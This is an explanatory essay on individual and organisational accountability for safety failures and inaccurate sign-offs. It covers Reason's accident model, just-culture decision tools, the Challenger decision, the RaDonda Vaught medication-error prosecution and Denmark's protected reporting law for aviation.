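# Individual and organisational accountability for safety failures: errors, falsification and inaccurate sign-offs

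## How accident models and just culture assign blame

Accountability for safety failures is about who answers for an accident, a near miss or a false assurance of safety, and how. Psychologists, sociologists, regulators and employers have developed the subject since the 1970s, mostly in aviation, medicine and nuclear power, and companies that build AI systems have recently had to address it too. Much of the subject concerns safety sign-offs, in which a person or body states that a system meets some safety condition and others rely on that statement when they decide to proceed. Examples include a mechanic initialling a repair, a technologist certifying that a unit of blood matches a patient, and a committee approving a launch.

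A sign-off is inaccurate if it was untrue when the signer gave it, whatever the signer knew. Some inaccurate sign-offs are good-faith errors, where the signer reasonably believed the statement. Others are falsifications, where the signer made or altered the record knowing it was untrue. Many fall between the two, where the signer did not know the statement was false but had skipped the check that would have shown it.

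When a signed safety statement proves false, an organisation can ask who signed it or how its own deadlines, staffing and procedures produced it. These inquiries interfere with each other, because the people best placed to explain how the statement came about have the most to fear from punishment. In *A new Just Culture algorithm*, the safety researcher Sidney Dekker advises organisations to ask what is responsible for a failure, not who, arguing that people's actions make sense once one understands the tools and tasks they had in front of them. This advice suits honest errors better than forged signatures. "Just culture" policies try to cover both by letting staff report honest errors without punishment while the organisation still sanctions reckless or deliberate wrongdoing.

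According to *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques*, the assumptions in an accident model shape the procedure that investigators follow and, through it, their results. Heinrich's domino model from the 1930s, for example, represents an accident as five falling dominoes: social environment and ancestry, the fault of the person, the unsafe act or condition, the accident, and the injury. All but the first mainly concern the individual, so an investigator who uses this model will usually blame a person.

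### Reason's model of an organisational accident

The British psychologist James Reason developed the model that most safety professionals now use. In *Human error*, Reason (2000) contrasts a "person approach", which attributes unsafe acts to forgetfulness, carelessness or recklessness, with a "system approach", which assumes that people will make errors and examines the conditions that provoke those errors or let them go uncaught.

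In the system approach, accidents start with decisions made by designers, builders, procedure writers and senior managers, far from the people who eventually trigger them. Whether mistaken or sensible, these decisions leave weaknesses in the system, which Reason calls latent conditions. They make errors more likely in the workplace through time pressure, understaffing, fatigue or poor equipment. They also leave lasting gaps in the system's protection, such as an alarm nobody trusts or a procedure nobody can follow. A latent condition can go unnoticed for years.

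Active failures are errors or violations by people in direct contact with the system, such as pilots, nurses and control-room operators. Their effect is immediate and usually brief. In Reason's example, operators at Chernobyl set off the explosion by breaking plant procedures and switching off successive safety systems. An investigator who takes the person approach would often stop there. Reason argues that nearly every such act has causes that go back in time and up through the levels of the organisation.

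Layers of defence stand between a hazard and the people it could harm. Some are engineered, like automatic shutdowns, some depend on people, and others depend on paperwork and administrative control. Reason compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice seldom matters, because the next slice stops the hazard. An accident happens when holes in all the slices line up for a moment.

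A sign-off is one of these slices, and an inaccurate one is a hole that can also weaken later slices, because the people doing later checks take the signature as proof that the earlier check was sound and may relax their own.

A case from a hospital blood bank illustrates the model. It comes from *Patient Safety and the “Just Culture”* (2001) by David Marx, an engineer and lawyer who brought just culture into American health care. A technologist saw on her screen that a patient had units of his or her own blood in store. On her way to the refrigerator, a colleague stopped her with a question. After helping, she took two units of donor blood instead, then matched and labelled them for the patient. A second technologist, about to issue the units, saw a computer warning and held them back, so the next slice in the model stopped the error that had passed through the first. The active failure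 was a lapse of memory. The latent condition was a routine in which anyone could interrupt a technologist and nothing made her check the order again afterwards.

If the hospital had dismissed her, her replacement would have walked to the same refrigerator, past the same colleagues, with the same chance of interruption. Reason compares active failures to mosquitoes, which people can swat one at a time but which keep coming until somebody drains the swamp. He also observes that the best people often make the worst mistakes and that mishaps fall into recurrent patterns whoever is on duty, which further weakens the case for dismissal. Marx's remedy for the blood bank was to have staff reconfirm the order after any interruption, as many pilots restart a checklist.

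Reason accepts that blaming individuals can be rational for managers. People find it more satisfying than criticising an institution, it is legally convenient (at least in Britain), and it separates the unsafe act from any responsibility of the organisation, which is plainly in managers' interests. But he objects that it wastes information. He cites a finding from aircraft maintenance that some 90% of quality lapses were blameless. If that is roughly right, an employer who punishes automatically will mostly punish people who had nothing to correct, and will hear less from everyone else.

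### Slips, mistakes and violations

"Error" covers several things that call for different treatment. Reason (1995), in *Understanding adverse events*, divides unsafe acts by their psychological cause. In a slip or lapse, the plan was right but the person failed to carry it out correctly, for example by reaching for the wrong switch or forgetting a step. In a mistake, the person carried out the plan as intended, but the plan was wrong. He divides mistakes into rule-based mistakes, where someone applies a familiar rule to a case it does not fit, and knowledge-based mistakes, where someone has no rule to follow and reasons badly from first principles. Slips, lapses and mistakes are problems in handling information. Violations, which are deliberate departures from a rule or procedure, are problems of motivation, so more information will not necessarily prevent them.

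The scheme separates sign-offs that look the same on paper. An inspector who ticks "pass" on the wrong line has made a slip. One who misreads test results and sincerely certifies the part has made a mistake. One who certifies it without doing the test, because forty more are waiting, has committed a violation. A better form might prevent the slip, and better training might prevent the mistake. An investigation of the violation should examine the backlog and what the inspector's supervisor said about it.

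Violation differs from falsification, however. In another of Marx's cases, a new phlebotomist, who draws blood, knows that she must label her tubes at the bedside. The bright lights annoy the patient, so she switches them off and labels the tubes at the nurses' station. A nurse has left an unlabelled tube from another patient there. The phlebotomist thinks it is one of her own that has rolled away and labels it with her patient's name. Her patient later receives blood of the wrong type and has a moderately severe reaction. The phlebotomist knowingly broke a rule and mislabelled a tube, but she believed the label was correct. People disagree about questions such as whether she had reasonable grounds for that belief, and the decision tree that Reason published in 1997 is meant to give them an orderly way to discuss such questions.

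### The culpability decision tree

The tree is a flowchart for judging how far a person deserves blame for an unsafe act. Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide by an industry and government group, reproduces it. It assumes that the act contributed to an accident or a serious incident. Where several acts did so, the investigator runs each one through the tree separately. The questions go from the most culpable possibility to the least:

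1. Did the person intend both the act and the harm? If so, the case is one of sabotage or something like it, and probably belongs with the police.
2. Was the person under the influence of alcohol or a drug? Taking a substance for recreation counts as worse than taking it for a medical condition, though Reason treats neither as blameless.
3. Did the person knowingly break a safe operating procedure? If so, the investigator has to look at the procedure as well. Where it was available, workable, intelligible and correct, the result is a possible reckless violation. Where it was not, the system induced the violation. The investigator also asks whether the breach had become part of local working practice.
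4. Would someone else have done the same? This is the substitution test. The investigator imagines a different person in the same circumstances, equally motivated, competent and qualified, and asks the person's peers whether that substitute could have made the same error. If yes, the person is probably blameless. If no, the investigator checks for poor training, poor selection or inexperience before considering negligence.
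5. Does the person have a history of unsafe acts? A record of this kind does not establish guilt. It may point to a need for training or counselling.

Reason and Alan Hobbs later added a foresight test, which comes before the substitution test. Investigators use it to decide whether the person knowingly did something that an average operator would recognise as making a dangerous error more likely. Examples include clowning about on the job and continuing to work while exhausted after a double shift. In the phlebotomist's case, anybody could have made the slip with the stray tube, but it was possible only because she had already left the bedside. An investigator applying the foresight test would ask whether an average phlebotomist would have seen the danger in leaving.

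Reason's tree handles falsification less well. Marx describes a third technologist, in a blood bank where two people had to review each unit before issue. One colleague was at dinner, and the technologist did not get on with the supervisor, who was the only other person available. She forged the absent colleague's initials and issued the unit. It was the correct unit, and the patient was not harmed. An investigator using the tree would find that she did not intend harm, that she was sober and, at the third question, that she knowingly broke a workable procedure, since she could have asked the supervisor. The result is "possible reckless violation", and Marx also classes her conduct as reckless. But the tree reaches this result because she skipped the review, and no branch deals with the forged initials. In a case about sign-offs, the forgery is arguably more serious, because it hid the missing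 check from everyone later in the process. On a strict reading, the tree would not apply to her at all, since nothing went wrong.

Organisations have since rearranged the questions. *A Guide to using the Fair Culture Flowchart* (2013), from the British railway operator Network Rail, starts with deliberate harm, followed by foresight, substitution and personal history. NHS England's *Being fair tool* (May 2025) starts with the substitution test, followed by foresight, including whether the protocol was workable, then recklessness, wilful neglect or intent to harm, and finally health and mitigating circumstances. It has no separate question about the person's history. Staff may use the tool only after an inquiry into the wider system has begun and has raised concerns about an individual, and a member of the patient safety team must apply it together with someone from the workforce team.

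The change of order can affect the outcome. Under Reason's sequence, an investigator considers whether the employee knowingly broke a sound rule before considering whether everyone else breaks it too. Under the NHS sequence, the investigator considers peers first. If they would have acted the same way, the inquiry returns to examining the system, unless someone still has concerns about recklessness, wilful neglect or malice. An employee who signed off work unchecked because the whole shift did so would probably be treated more leniently under the NHS tool.

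### Marx's three categories

In 2001, Marx sorted employers' discipline policies by what they punish. Outcome-based policies punish harm. In his example, a Texas hospital gave nurses points for medication errors and could dismiss anyone with more than 55. A patient's death alone added 70, so one fatal error was enough, while an intoxicated nurse who harmed nobody might get 10 or 20. Rule-based policies punish deliberate breaches. These are easy to apply, but Marx reports that more than half of the maintenance mishaps at one American airline involved a knowing violation of company policy, mostly because norms had developed that workers did not know were dangerous. If a company disciplines every such breach, employees will say only that everyone was following procedure. Marx preferred risk-based policies, under which the employer asks whether the person consciously disregarded a substantial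 and unjustifiable risk.

At that stage he used four overlapping labels: human error, negligence, recklessness and intentional rule violation. By 2007, when the American government patient-safety site PSNet published the interview *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD*, he had reduced them to three. Human error is inadvertent, such as drifting over the speed limit without noticing. At-risk behaviour is a shortcut someone takes believing it is safe or justified, such as when a nurse doesn't check a second identifier because they know the patient. Reckless behaviour is a choice to put others in harm's way, and his example is drunk driving.

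Hospitals have turned the scheme into charts that set a response for each category. Under the chart at UMMS, a Maryland hospital group, managers must console the person after a human error, coach after at-risk behaviour, and consider remedial or corrective action after reckless behaviour. In all three cases they must also look for a failure of the system. Marx thinks punishment is right for recklessness, which he considers rare. He says hospital staff name at-risk behaviour as the largest source of harm.

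Under just culture, an employer should judge the quality of a choice, not its result. A reckless surgeon whose patient is unharmed deserves the same response as one whose patient dies. Marx found that hospitals did not follow this principle. They tended to leave doctors alone when no harm followed, and staff had quite different ideas of how accountable a doctor and a nurse should be for skipping the same hand-washing.

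Marx's boundary between at-risk and reckless behaviour can also move. When hospitals introduced the surgical "time out", a pause in which the team confirms the patient and procedure before cutting, skipping it counted as reckless. Compliance then slipped, and Marx says that if a hospital tolerates the omission, it becomes merely at-risk again. An employer that declares something reckless has to act on that declaration, or staff will stop taking it seriously.

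### High reliability, normal accidents and drift

If latent conditions cause most accidents, it matters whether organisations can control them. Researchers including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts at Berkeley, and Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe at the University of Michigan, studied organisations that seemed to do so. Nuclear aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power plants run hazardous operations under great time pressure, with far fewer serious accidents than their complexity would suggest. According to Reason's summary of the findings, these high-reliability organisations are hierarchical in routine work but hand control to the experts on the spot in an emergency. They rehearse failures and try to imagine new ones. Their staff expect to make errors and train to catch them.

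How such organisations respond to a single error matters most for accountability. According to *Individual and Collective Mindfulness*, they commend and reward people for reporting their errors and close calls, and they treat a failure that looks isolated as probably the result of many earlier causes combining. After finding one bad sign-off, they would look for others like it.

The sociologist Charles Perrow was much less hopeful. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his analysis of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he sorted technologies by two properties. In a complex system, parts interact in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot easily detect. In a tightly coupled system, one event follows another so fast, and with so little slack, that nobody can intervene. Where both properties hold, small failures will sooner or later combine into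 a large one, however careful the staff are. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the structure of the system. Extra safeguards may not help, since each one adds parts that can interact. On this view, it makes little sense to blame the operator, and reforming the organisation has limited effect. It also places the most responsibility on those who chose to build and run the system.

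The dispute is hard to settle. A few years without a catastrophe is weak evidence of safety when catastrophes are rare anyway, and the organisations in the high-reliability studies were chosen for their good records. On the other side, *Preventing slips, overruns, and cancellations*, which reviews accident research as background to another subject, concludes that accidents in different industries have similar causes. That would be surprising if most accidents came from freak interactions peculiar to one design. Many people draw on both sides, and the Institute of Medicine's *To Err Is Human* (2000), the American report that made medical error a public issue, relies heavily on both Perrow and Reason. Perrow's argument implies that when nobody fully understands a system, even an honest signer cannot know enough to declare it safe without qualification.

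Diane Vaughan, another sociologist, showed in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) how conscientious people can approve a series of risks that ends in disaster. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off in January 1986, killing all seven crew. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, past the rubber O-rings that should have sealed it. Engineers had found damaged O-rings on boosters from earlier flights since 1981, although the design allowed for no such damage. Each time, they analysed the damage, concluded that enough margin remained, and recorded the risk as acceptable in the formal review before the next flight. They then judged any new damage against what they had already accepted. On the eve of the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued against flying in unusually cold weather. NASA managers challenged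 their data, and Thiokol's managers overruled them and signed a recommendation to launch. Vaughan found that managers had largely followed the rules, although she had expected to find that they broke them to keep to a schedule. They worked in a culture where the accepted idea of what was safe had slowly changed, a process she called the normalisation of deviance.

Her finding exposes a weakness in the substitution test. If a whole group's standards have drifted, any member would have signed, so every member passes. That is fair to the individual, but the test measures conduct against the group's actual standard at the time, which may be what failed. A pass in such a case should worry the organisation more than a fail, which might concern only one person.

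### Dekker's objection: who draws the line

All of these schemes aim to separate acceptable from unacceptable conduct. Dekker (2008), in the article *Just culture*, argues that they misunderstand the task. He holds that people assign culpability afterwards, by choosing one description of what happened over other available ones, rather than discovering it in the act itself. On this view, who gets to draw the line matters more than where it is drawn.

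He goes through the tree to show that answering its questions only requires more judgments. Someone has to decide what intent is and who proves it, and whether the worker "violated" a procedure or adapted it, as people at work constantly must when written instructions do not fit the situation. Training that looks deficient from one angle may be above the industry's standard from another. Legal definitions of negligence also require judgment, because somebody has to interpret words like "reasonable", "prudent" and "normal".

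Dekker's main illustration is a British heart surgeon who moved to New Zealand, where three patients died during or just after his operations. Prosecutors charged him with manslaughter. Dekker points out that one could equally have described the deaths as a failure to integrate foreign doctors, or as a failure to check surgeons' skills regularly, as airlines check pilots every six months. They could also be seen as a failure of the hospital, which had no proper quality control and, the surgeon testified, gave him medical students as assistants when he should have had junior doctors. Each description leads to a different remedy, and describing the deaths as a crime leads to punishment.

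Everyone who might draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct has some stake in where it falls. A regulator may prosecute an individual to distract from its own poor oversight. A professional board may sacrifice a member to protect the profession's standing. Inside a company, Dekker would have a separate safety department handle the aftermath, rather than leave the first response to the person's direct manager. He would also involve practitioners from the same trade.

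Dekker later developed this into an alternative, restorative just culture. The third edition of his book *Just Culture* contrasts it with retributive accountability, which is based on three questions: which rule was broken, who broke it, and what should the consequences be? Restorative just culture starts from three others, which NHS England now prints ahead of its own test: who is hurt, what do they need, and whose responsibility is it to meet that need? Those hurt may include the member of staff. Accountability here means giving an account, then helping to put right the conditions that led to the harm. At least one British hospital trust, Mersey Care, has reorganised its practice along these lines, according to a case study listed by the Social Partnership Forum.

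Reason and Marx partly concede this. In his foreword to the aviation guide, Reason writes that an organisation must first negotiate where the line goes, and that there will always be a grey area to decide case by case. Marx says that local culture determines what counts as reckless. Dekker allows that the tree's questions may be a good start and that making such judgments is not impossible, but he objects to the pretence that a clear line is enough. Dekker still disagrees with them about whether to keep a threshold for punishment at all, and here Reason's reply has some force. An organisation that declines to draw a line still has to deal with anyone who repeatedly and wilfully endangers others, and colleagues will notice if it does nothing.

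Dekker's argument also works better for some inaccurate sign-offs than for others. It works well when the question is whether an engineer was "reasonable" to trust a test rig, because the answer depends on who is asking. It works less well when the question is whether the engineer knew, when signing, that nobody had run the test. That is a matter of fact, even if it is hard to prove and people disagree about what consequences it deserves. The restorative questions still apply to a falsified record, since people relied on it and may have come to harm, but answering them does not establish whether anyone can rely on that engineer's future sign-offs.

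### Whether system explanations let people off

A blunter criticism is that explaining failures by the system gives wrongdoers an excuse. If every act can be traced to causes in the organisation, the wrongdoer can blame the organisation, which cannot answer for the act because it is not a particular person.

The charge that system models excuse wrongdoers has some basis. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* says that Reason's model draws attention to the system and to randomness rather than to the individual and deliberate action. Holes that line up by chance are a poor description of someone who makes a hole and conceals it. Dekker recommends that organisations abolish financial and professional penalties after an incident, which, read literally, would protect a forger too. Reason, however, criticised the "no-blame" policies of the 1990s for failing to confront people who wilfully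 did dangerous things and for lacking a proper way to tell culpable acts from blameless ones. He offered his decision tree as a way to make that distinction, and he reports that aviation organisations which had begun to make it judged only around 10 per cent of contributing acts culpable. On this view, the system approach excuses most people because they deserve to be excused, and keeps sanctions for the rest. Marx likewise insists that every organisation he knows of, even those that profess to be "blame-free", would discipline someone for recklessness towards the safety of others.

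The charge about managers is harder to answer. Reason replies that the older approach protects them better, since an inquiry that finds a culprit on the shop floor goes no further. Later tools try to include managers explicitly. Network Rail's flowchart leads to a table of recommended actions for the individual and for the individual's manager. Patrick Hudson, a Dutch psychologist, expanded Reason's tree for Shell into a chart that assigns duties to workers, supervisors and management for each type of violation. Where staff cannot both follow a procedure and get the job done, the chart blames everyone for not playing their part. Workers must report these situations, supervisors must investigate and listen to them, and management must find out how anyone came to sign off such a poor procedure.

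Dekker adds that a blame-free system can still hold people accountable. Frontline workers have a "discretionary space" in which they make decisions that no system can make for them, and they are responsible for what they do in it. Managers must make clear where that space begins and ends. If they give workers too little authority before an event and then hold them answerable for everything after it, they are changing the limits of that space to suit themselves.

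Still, a decision tree that starts from an unsafe act works best on people close to the event. A manager who cut an inspection team three years earlier committed no unsafe act in the ordinary sense, broke no procedure, and would very likely pass the substitution test, since most managers with that budget would have made the same cut. Retributive accountability is therefore hard to apply to the manager. Dekker's forward-looking version works rather better, because the manager can be held to account for whether the inspectors came back.

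## A nurse convicted for a fatal drug error, and the effect of punishment on reporting

In December 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, Tennessee, gave a patient a paralysing drug instead of a sedative, and the patient died. Vaught admitted the mistake as soon as a colleague pointed it out. In 2022 a jury convicted her of two felonies. American prosecutors rarely bring charges over medical errors, even fatal ones. Licensing boards and civil courts usually handle them. Nursing and medical organisations warned that the case would make nurses less willing to disclose their mistakes. Danish air traffic control provides some evidence on whether punishment has this effect.

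### The error

The fullest account is in the *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2018), an inspection report by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare. Charlene Murphey, 75, came into hospital on 24 December with bleeding in the brain. Two days later she was awake and alert, and staff took her to radiology for a PET scan. She was claustrophobic and asked for something to calm her. A doctor ordered two milligrams of Versed, a brand name for the sedative midazolam, and the hospital pharmacy verified the order at 2.49 pm.

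Radiology's own nurses declined to give the drug because somebody would have to watch the patient afterwards. A technician told the inspectors that Murphey's nurse then said Murphey would not need monitoring and promised to send a colleague. ZDoggMD's *Incident Report 203*, a medical broadcaster's commentary on the case, reproduces parts of the inspectors' report, including this interview. The colleague was Vaught, who was working as a "help-all nurse", a role she said had no job description. She was also training a new nurse.

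Nurses at Vanderbilt took drugs from an automated cabinet, which normally releases what a pharmacist has approved for the patient. Vaught looked for Versed under Murphey's name and could not find it. According to a trial summary from the University of Florida (2022), it was there under its generic name. She switched the cabinet to override, which lets a nurse take a drug before a pharmacist has reviewed the order. While talking to the trainee, she typed "VE" and took the first drug on the list, vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing, but leaves the patient conscious.

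Vaught read the back of the vial to see how much liquid to mix with the powder, but did not check the name. She put the vial in a bag and wrote "PET scan, Versed 1-2 mg" on it. In radiology she confirmed who the patient was, injected what she later thought was about one milligram, and left. Murphey then lay alone for up to half an hour. The technicians could see her on a camera, but the picture was not sharp enough to show whether she was breathing. One technician thought her eyes were closed because the light was bothering her. A porter found her unresponsive, and the emergency call went out at 3.29 pm. Staff restarted her heart, but her brain did not recover, and she died early the next morning.

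Back in intensive care, Murphey's nurse looked in the bag and told Vaught that the vial was not Versed. Vaught said she went straight to the room where the doctors were discussing what had happened and told them she had given vecuronium. She did not write it in the chart. She said her manager had told her that the new computer system would record it automatically, but the inspectors found neither drug in the record.

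### What the nurse did and what the hospital had left in place

Vaught's active failures were using the override, choosing the first name on the list, not reading the label, and leaving the bedside. Leaving may have mattered most. According to guidance on paralysing drugs quoted by CMS, patients have died or suffered permanent injury when nobody able to intervene saw the paralysis. A nurse who stayed would probably have noticed that Murphey had stopped breathing and could have called for help to ventilate her.

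Several latent conditions made these failures easier to commit or harder to catch. *Avoiding the blame game in preventing medical errors*, a commentary from the patient-safety organisation ECRI, points out that the hospital had set up the cabinet to show only generic names, so a nurse who typed the start of a brand name would see other drugs instead of the one she wanted. ECRI also asks whether the cabinet should have released vecuronium on override at all. Radiology had no working barcode system to check the drug against the patient's order. Vaught looked for a scanner there, and the hospital's plan to install one was still pending when inspectors visited ten months later. The hospital's policy on high-risk drugs listed vecuronium but gave no guidance on monitoring patients who had received such drugs.

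Witnesses disagreed about how routine overrides were. Vaught told the state nursing board that staff used them every day, and that the hospital had told them to because a 2017 upgrade to its records system was delaying the cabinets. KFF Health News' *In Nurse’s Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears ‘Heavy’ Responsibility for Patient Death* reports that Ethan Gulley, a former Vanderbilt nurse called by the prosecution, testified that all the hospital's nurses were having delays in late 2017 and could use overrides to get round them. The hospital's medication safety officer testified that the problems had ended weeks before Murphey's death. Vanderbilt has neither confirmed nor denied that overrides were widespread.

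The delays do not explain the mix-up very well. The pharmacy had verified the order ten minutes before Vaught opened the cabinet, so the sedative was available, but she did not find it because of the name it was listed under. The frequency of overrides does affect how one judges her, though, because a warning that nurses click through several times a shift probably loses much of its effect.

The hospital's later changes show how much the cabinet contributed to the error. A working group met in January 2018, and from 1 March the cabinets no longer released vecuronium on override. The group left a similar drug, rocuronium, on the override list because staff might need it in an emergency. After the federal inspection, the hospital went further by requiring nurses to type "PARA" to find any paralysing drug and showing them a warning that the patient must be on a ventilator. Under that system,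 Vaught's search for "VE" would not have brought up a paralysing drug. Until the first change, any other Vanderbilt nurse could have typed the same two letters and got vecuronium.

### What the hospital told the authorities

At 6.36 pm on the day of the error, a doctor wrote in Murphey's notes that an incorrect medication might have contributed to her collapse. According to KFF Health News, the hospital nevertheless told the county medical examiner's office that she had died of natural causes and did not mention vecuronium. Inspectors confirmed that a doctor had called the medical examiner, but found no record that the doctor had disclosed the error. Under Tennessee's handbook for medical examiners, a death cannot count as natural if an unnatural act contributed to it in any way.

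The statement to the medical examiner was therefore an inaccurate sign-off, whether or not the person who made it knew it was wrong. This mattered because the medical examiner relies partly on such reports to decide whether to investigate a death. The hospital also failed to notify state and federal regulators, although the law required it to. It dismissed Vaught in early January and reached a settlement with Murphey's family that barred them from discussing the death publicly. In its plan of correction, Vanderbilt said it was not admitting that the inspectors' allegations were true.

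The regulators learned of the error in 2018 from an anonymous tip. Federal inspectors began a visit on 31 October, after which they declared that the hospital's failings put all its patients in immediate jeopardy. They also criticised its internal review for not analysing every cause of the death, and noted that staff training had begun more than two months after the patient died. The finding put the hospital's Medicare payments at risk until the agency accepted a correction plan on 29 November, as Nashville Medical News' *Vanderbilt Comments on Patient Error, CMS Corrective Action Plan* (2018) reported.

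Vanderbilt received no other penalty. Ramona Smith, the state agent who led the criminal investigation, testified that she had looked only at Vaught's error. The natural-death finding had seemed odd to her, but she did not investigate it as a possible crime. She also said it emerged at a January 2019 meeting that the state health department thought the hospital bore a "heavy burden of responsibility". A department lawyer had explained that the department could not discipline anyone for a malpractice error short of gross negligence.

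### The licence, the verdict and the sentence

The health department at first took no action against Vaught either. In a 2018 letter it concluded that her case "did not merit further action", according to The Independent's *Former nurse sentenced for dosing error seeks license return*. The Tennessee Bureau of Investigation announced her indictment in February 2019, and that September the state reversed its decision and reopened the question of her licence.

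The nursing board revoked Vaught's licence in July 2021, fined her $3,000 and ordered her to pay up to $60,000 in costs. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices argued in *Tennessee Board of Nursing’s unjust decision to revoke nurse’s license* that the board had set patient safety back by 25 years. Vaught contended in court that the 2018 letter should have settled the matter, but the judges held that closing the first complaint had not been a final decision, according to Midpage's case summary, *RaDonda Vaught v. Tennessee Board*. A nurse who admits an error in Tennessee therefore cannot rely on an early letter stating that the state will take no action against her.

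Vaught stood trial in March 2022 for reckless homicide and abuse of an impaired adult. The jury instead convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult, which carried up to eight years in prison. In May, Judge Jennifer Smith gave her three years' probation, after which the court would erase the conviction. Prosecutors had not opposed probation. The judge called the error a "terrible, terrible mistake" and said Vaught had shown credible remorse, according to KFF Health News' *No Prison Time for Tennessee Nurse Convicted of Fatal Drug Error*. Murphey's son told the court that his mother would not have wanted Vaught to go to prison, but that his father wanted the maximum sentence.

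### Whether the nurse was reckless

The prosecution based its case on the override. Vaught chose to leave the list of drugs a pharmacist had approved for Murphey and open a much longer one. A red box on the screen warned that overrides were for urgent orders, and this order was not urgent. The scan could not start until an hour after the technician injected a radioactive tracer, so Vaught had time to ring the pharmacy or ask a colleague.

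By using the override, Vaught also bypassed the pharmacist's check, which left her own checks as the main protection against a wrong drug. Prosecutors stressed that Versed is a liquid and vecuronium a powder, so she should have realised something was wrong when she had to mix the drug. She read the instructions on the vial but missed the drug's name and a red cap printed with the words "WARNING: PARALYZING AGENT". After giving the injection, she left the patient, whom she believed she had just sedated.

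One can extend the argument from the override to the injection itself. A nurse who injects a drug without reading its name knows, or could know with a moment's thought, that she has not checked what is in the syringe. On this view, she consciously took a risk by injecting it unchecked, and her sincere belief that the drug was Versed does not excuse her. It would be strange if a professional could escape a finding of recklessness by being so careless that she noticed nothing.

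But recklessness requires being aware of a risk and disregarding it, while negligence means failing to notice a risk that one should have noticed. Each warning Vaught missed makes her look more careless, but it is also evidence that she had not noticed the danger. She had no motive to inject a drug she doubted. The only safeguard she certainly bypassed on purpose was one that, by her account and Gulley's, the hospital's nurses routinely bypassed. The indictment charged her with reckless homicide, but the jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide, which is consistent with this reading.

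Reason's decision tree does not settle the matter either, although nobody claimed that Vaught meant any harm. How it classifies the override depends on whether the normal procedure was workable. If the cabinets were still causing delays and managers had told nurses to override them, the override was a "system-induced violation". If the medication safety officer was right that the hospital had fixed the problem weeks earlier, it could be a "possible reckless violation".

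Whether Vaught's failure to read the label was a violation or an error depends on what she was thinking. Hospital policy required nurses to confirm the right patient, drug, dose, route and time. If she knowingly skipped the drug check, it was a violation. If she looked at the vial and assumed it was the right drug, it was an error, and the investigator next applies the substitution test by asking her peers whether they might have done the same.

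Vaught's peers disagreed with one another about her. Tennessee Board of Nursing's *Disciplinary Hearing* (2021) lists three advanced practice nurses and a licensed practical nurse as the members present when the board opened its hearing. The board voted unanimously to revoke her licence, and one member said she had ignored "too many nursing flags", according to NewsChannel 5's *'That is the unsafest practice there is.'* (2021). At the sentencing, hundreds of people, many of them nurses, demonstrated in her support outside the court, and a common remark was "It could have been me". Neither group was neutral, because the board knew that the patient had died and that prosecutors had charged Vaught, and the demonstrators had come out of sympathy for her. A better test would give nurses the same cabinet and the same vial without telling them what had happened, and count how many made the same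 mistake.

Her leaving the bedside is harder to defend, because it would have been risky even if the drug had been Versed. Radiology's nurses had refused the job for that reason, which suggests that at least some of her peers would have recognised the danger. In her favour, the hospital had no clear rule on monitoring, and the patient's own nurse had reportedly said that monitoring was unnecessary.

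An investigator could therefore reach almost any of the tree's middle outcomes without misusing it. Marx's risk-based approach gives a clearer answer if one accepts the jury's view of the facts. As GAIN Working Group E explains it, employees should not be punished for failing to recognise a risk they should have known about. Criminal negligence usually means something worse than ordinary negligence, so the jury may have seen Vaught's conduct as more serious than the group had in mind. Even so, the court punished a kind of fault that, under just culture, would normally lead to coaching and a redesigned cabinet. It also punished an outcome, because if Vaught had noticed the cap at Murphey's bedside and put the syringe away, there would have been no homicide to prosecute, even though her choices up to that point would have been the same.

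### Whether punishment makes people careful or silent

Lawyers have long disagreed about whether punishing negligence does any good, and GAIN Working Group E quote both sides. The commentary to the Model Penal Code, an influential American draft of criminal law, argues that people who know they may be convicted for inadvertently creating a risk have an extra motive to take care before they act. The legal scholars Paul Robinson and Jane Grall reply that a negligent person is unaware of the danger, and so arguably is not to blame and cannot be deterred.

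Vaught's case offers a little support for each argument. Theresa Collins, a travel nurse from Georgia, told KFF Health News that because of the trial she would no longer use overrides for anything beyond basic saline, even if patients had to wait. The prosecution therefore changed a deliberate practice for at least one nurse. It is less clear that prosecution would help a nurse who sincerely believes she is holding the right vial. Collins's caution could also harm patients, because overrides exist to get drugs to people quickly in emergencies. Her remark is one person's statement of intent, and it concerns overrides rather than reporting mistakes.

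The organisations that predicted less reporting of errors made a plausible argument, but they did not measure the effect. Tina Vinsant, who organised the protest at the sentencing, said her group had spoken to Tennessee lawmakers about protecting nurses from prosecution for medical errors and would seek similar bills in every state. Denmark had already passed a law of this kind for aviation and published figures from before and after the change.

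### Denmark's law protecting people who report

In 2000, Danish aviation bodies became concerned that air traffic controllers were not reporting losses of separation, in which aircraft come closer together than the rules allow. Controllers feared sanctions, particularly when they were partly at fault, and without their reports nobody else could learn from these incidents. The chairman of the controllers' association described the problem on prime-time television, and a parliamentary committee asked the industry to explain it. The resulting law came into force in August 2001, according to *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper Denmark presented to a conference of ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency.

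The law requires controllers, pilots, certified mechanics and airports to report safety occurrences, and they can be fined if they do not. Those who report within 72 hours are immune from prosecution and discipline for the event, unless it involved an accident, sabotage, substance abuse or gross negligence. Investigators must keep the reporter's identity secret, and it is an offence to reveal it.

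SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) explains that if a pilot reports an air traffic controller's mistake, the controller keeps the protection only by reporting it too. Staying silent is therefore risky whenever somebody else may have noticed. The employer can still retrain a controller or remove one who is no longer competent, but not as a punishment.

The best-known figures come from Peter Majgård Nørbjerg, head of incident investigation at Denmark's air traffic service, Naviair. Controllers filed 15 reports in the year before the change and 980 in the year after. The regulator's figures are similar. It received 3,617 reports from all of Danish aviation in 2002, of which about 24 per cent, or roughly 870, concerned air traffic.

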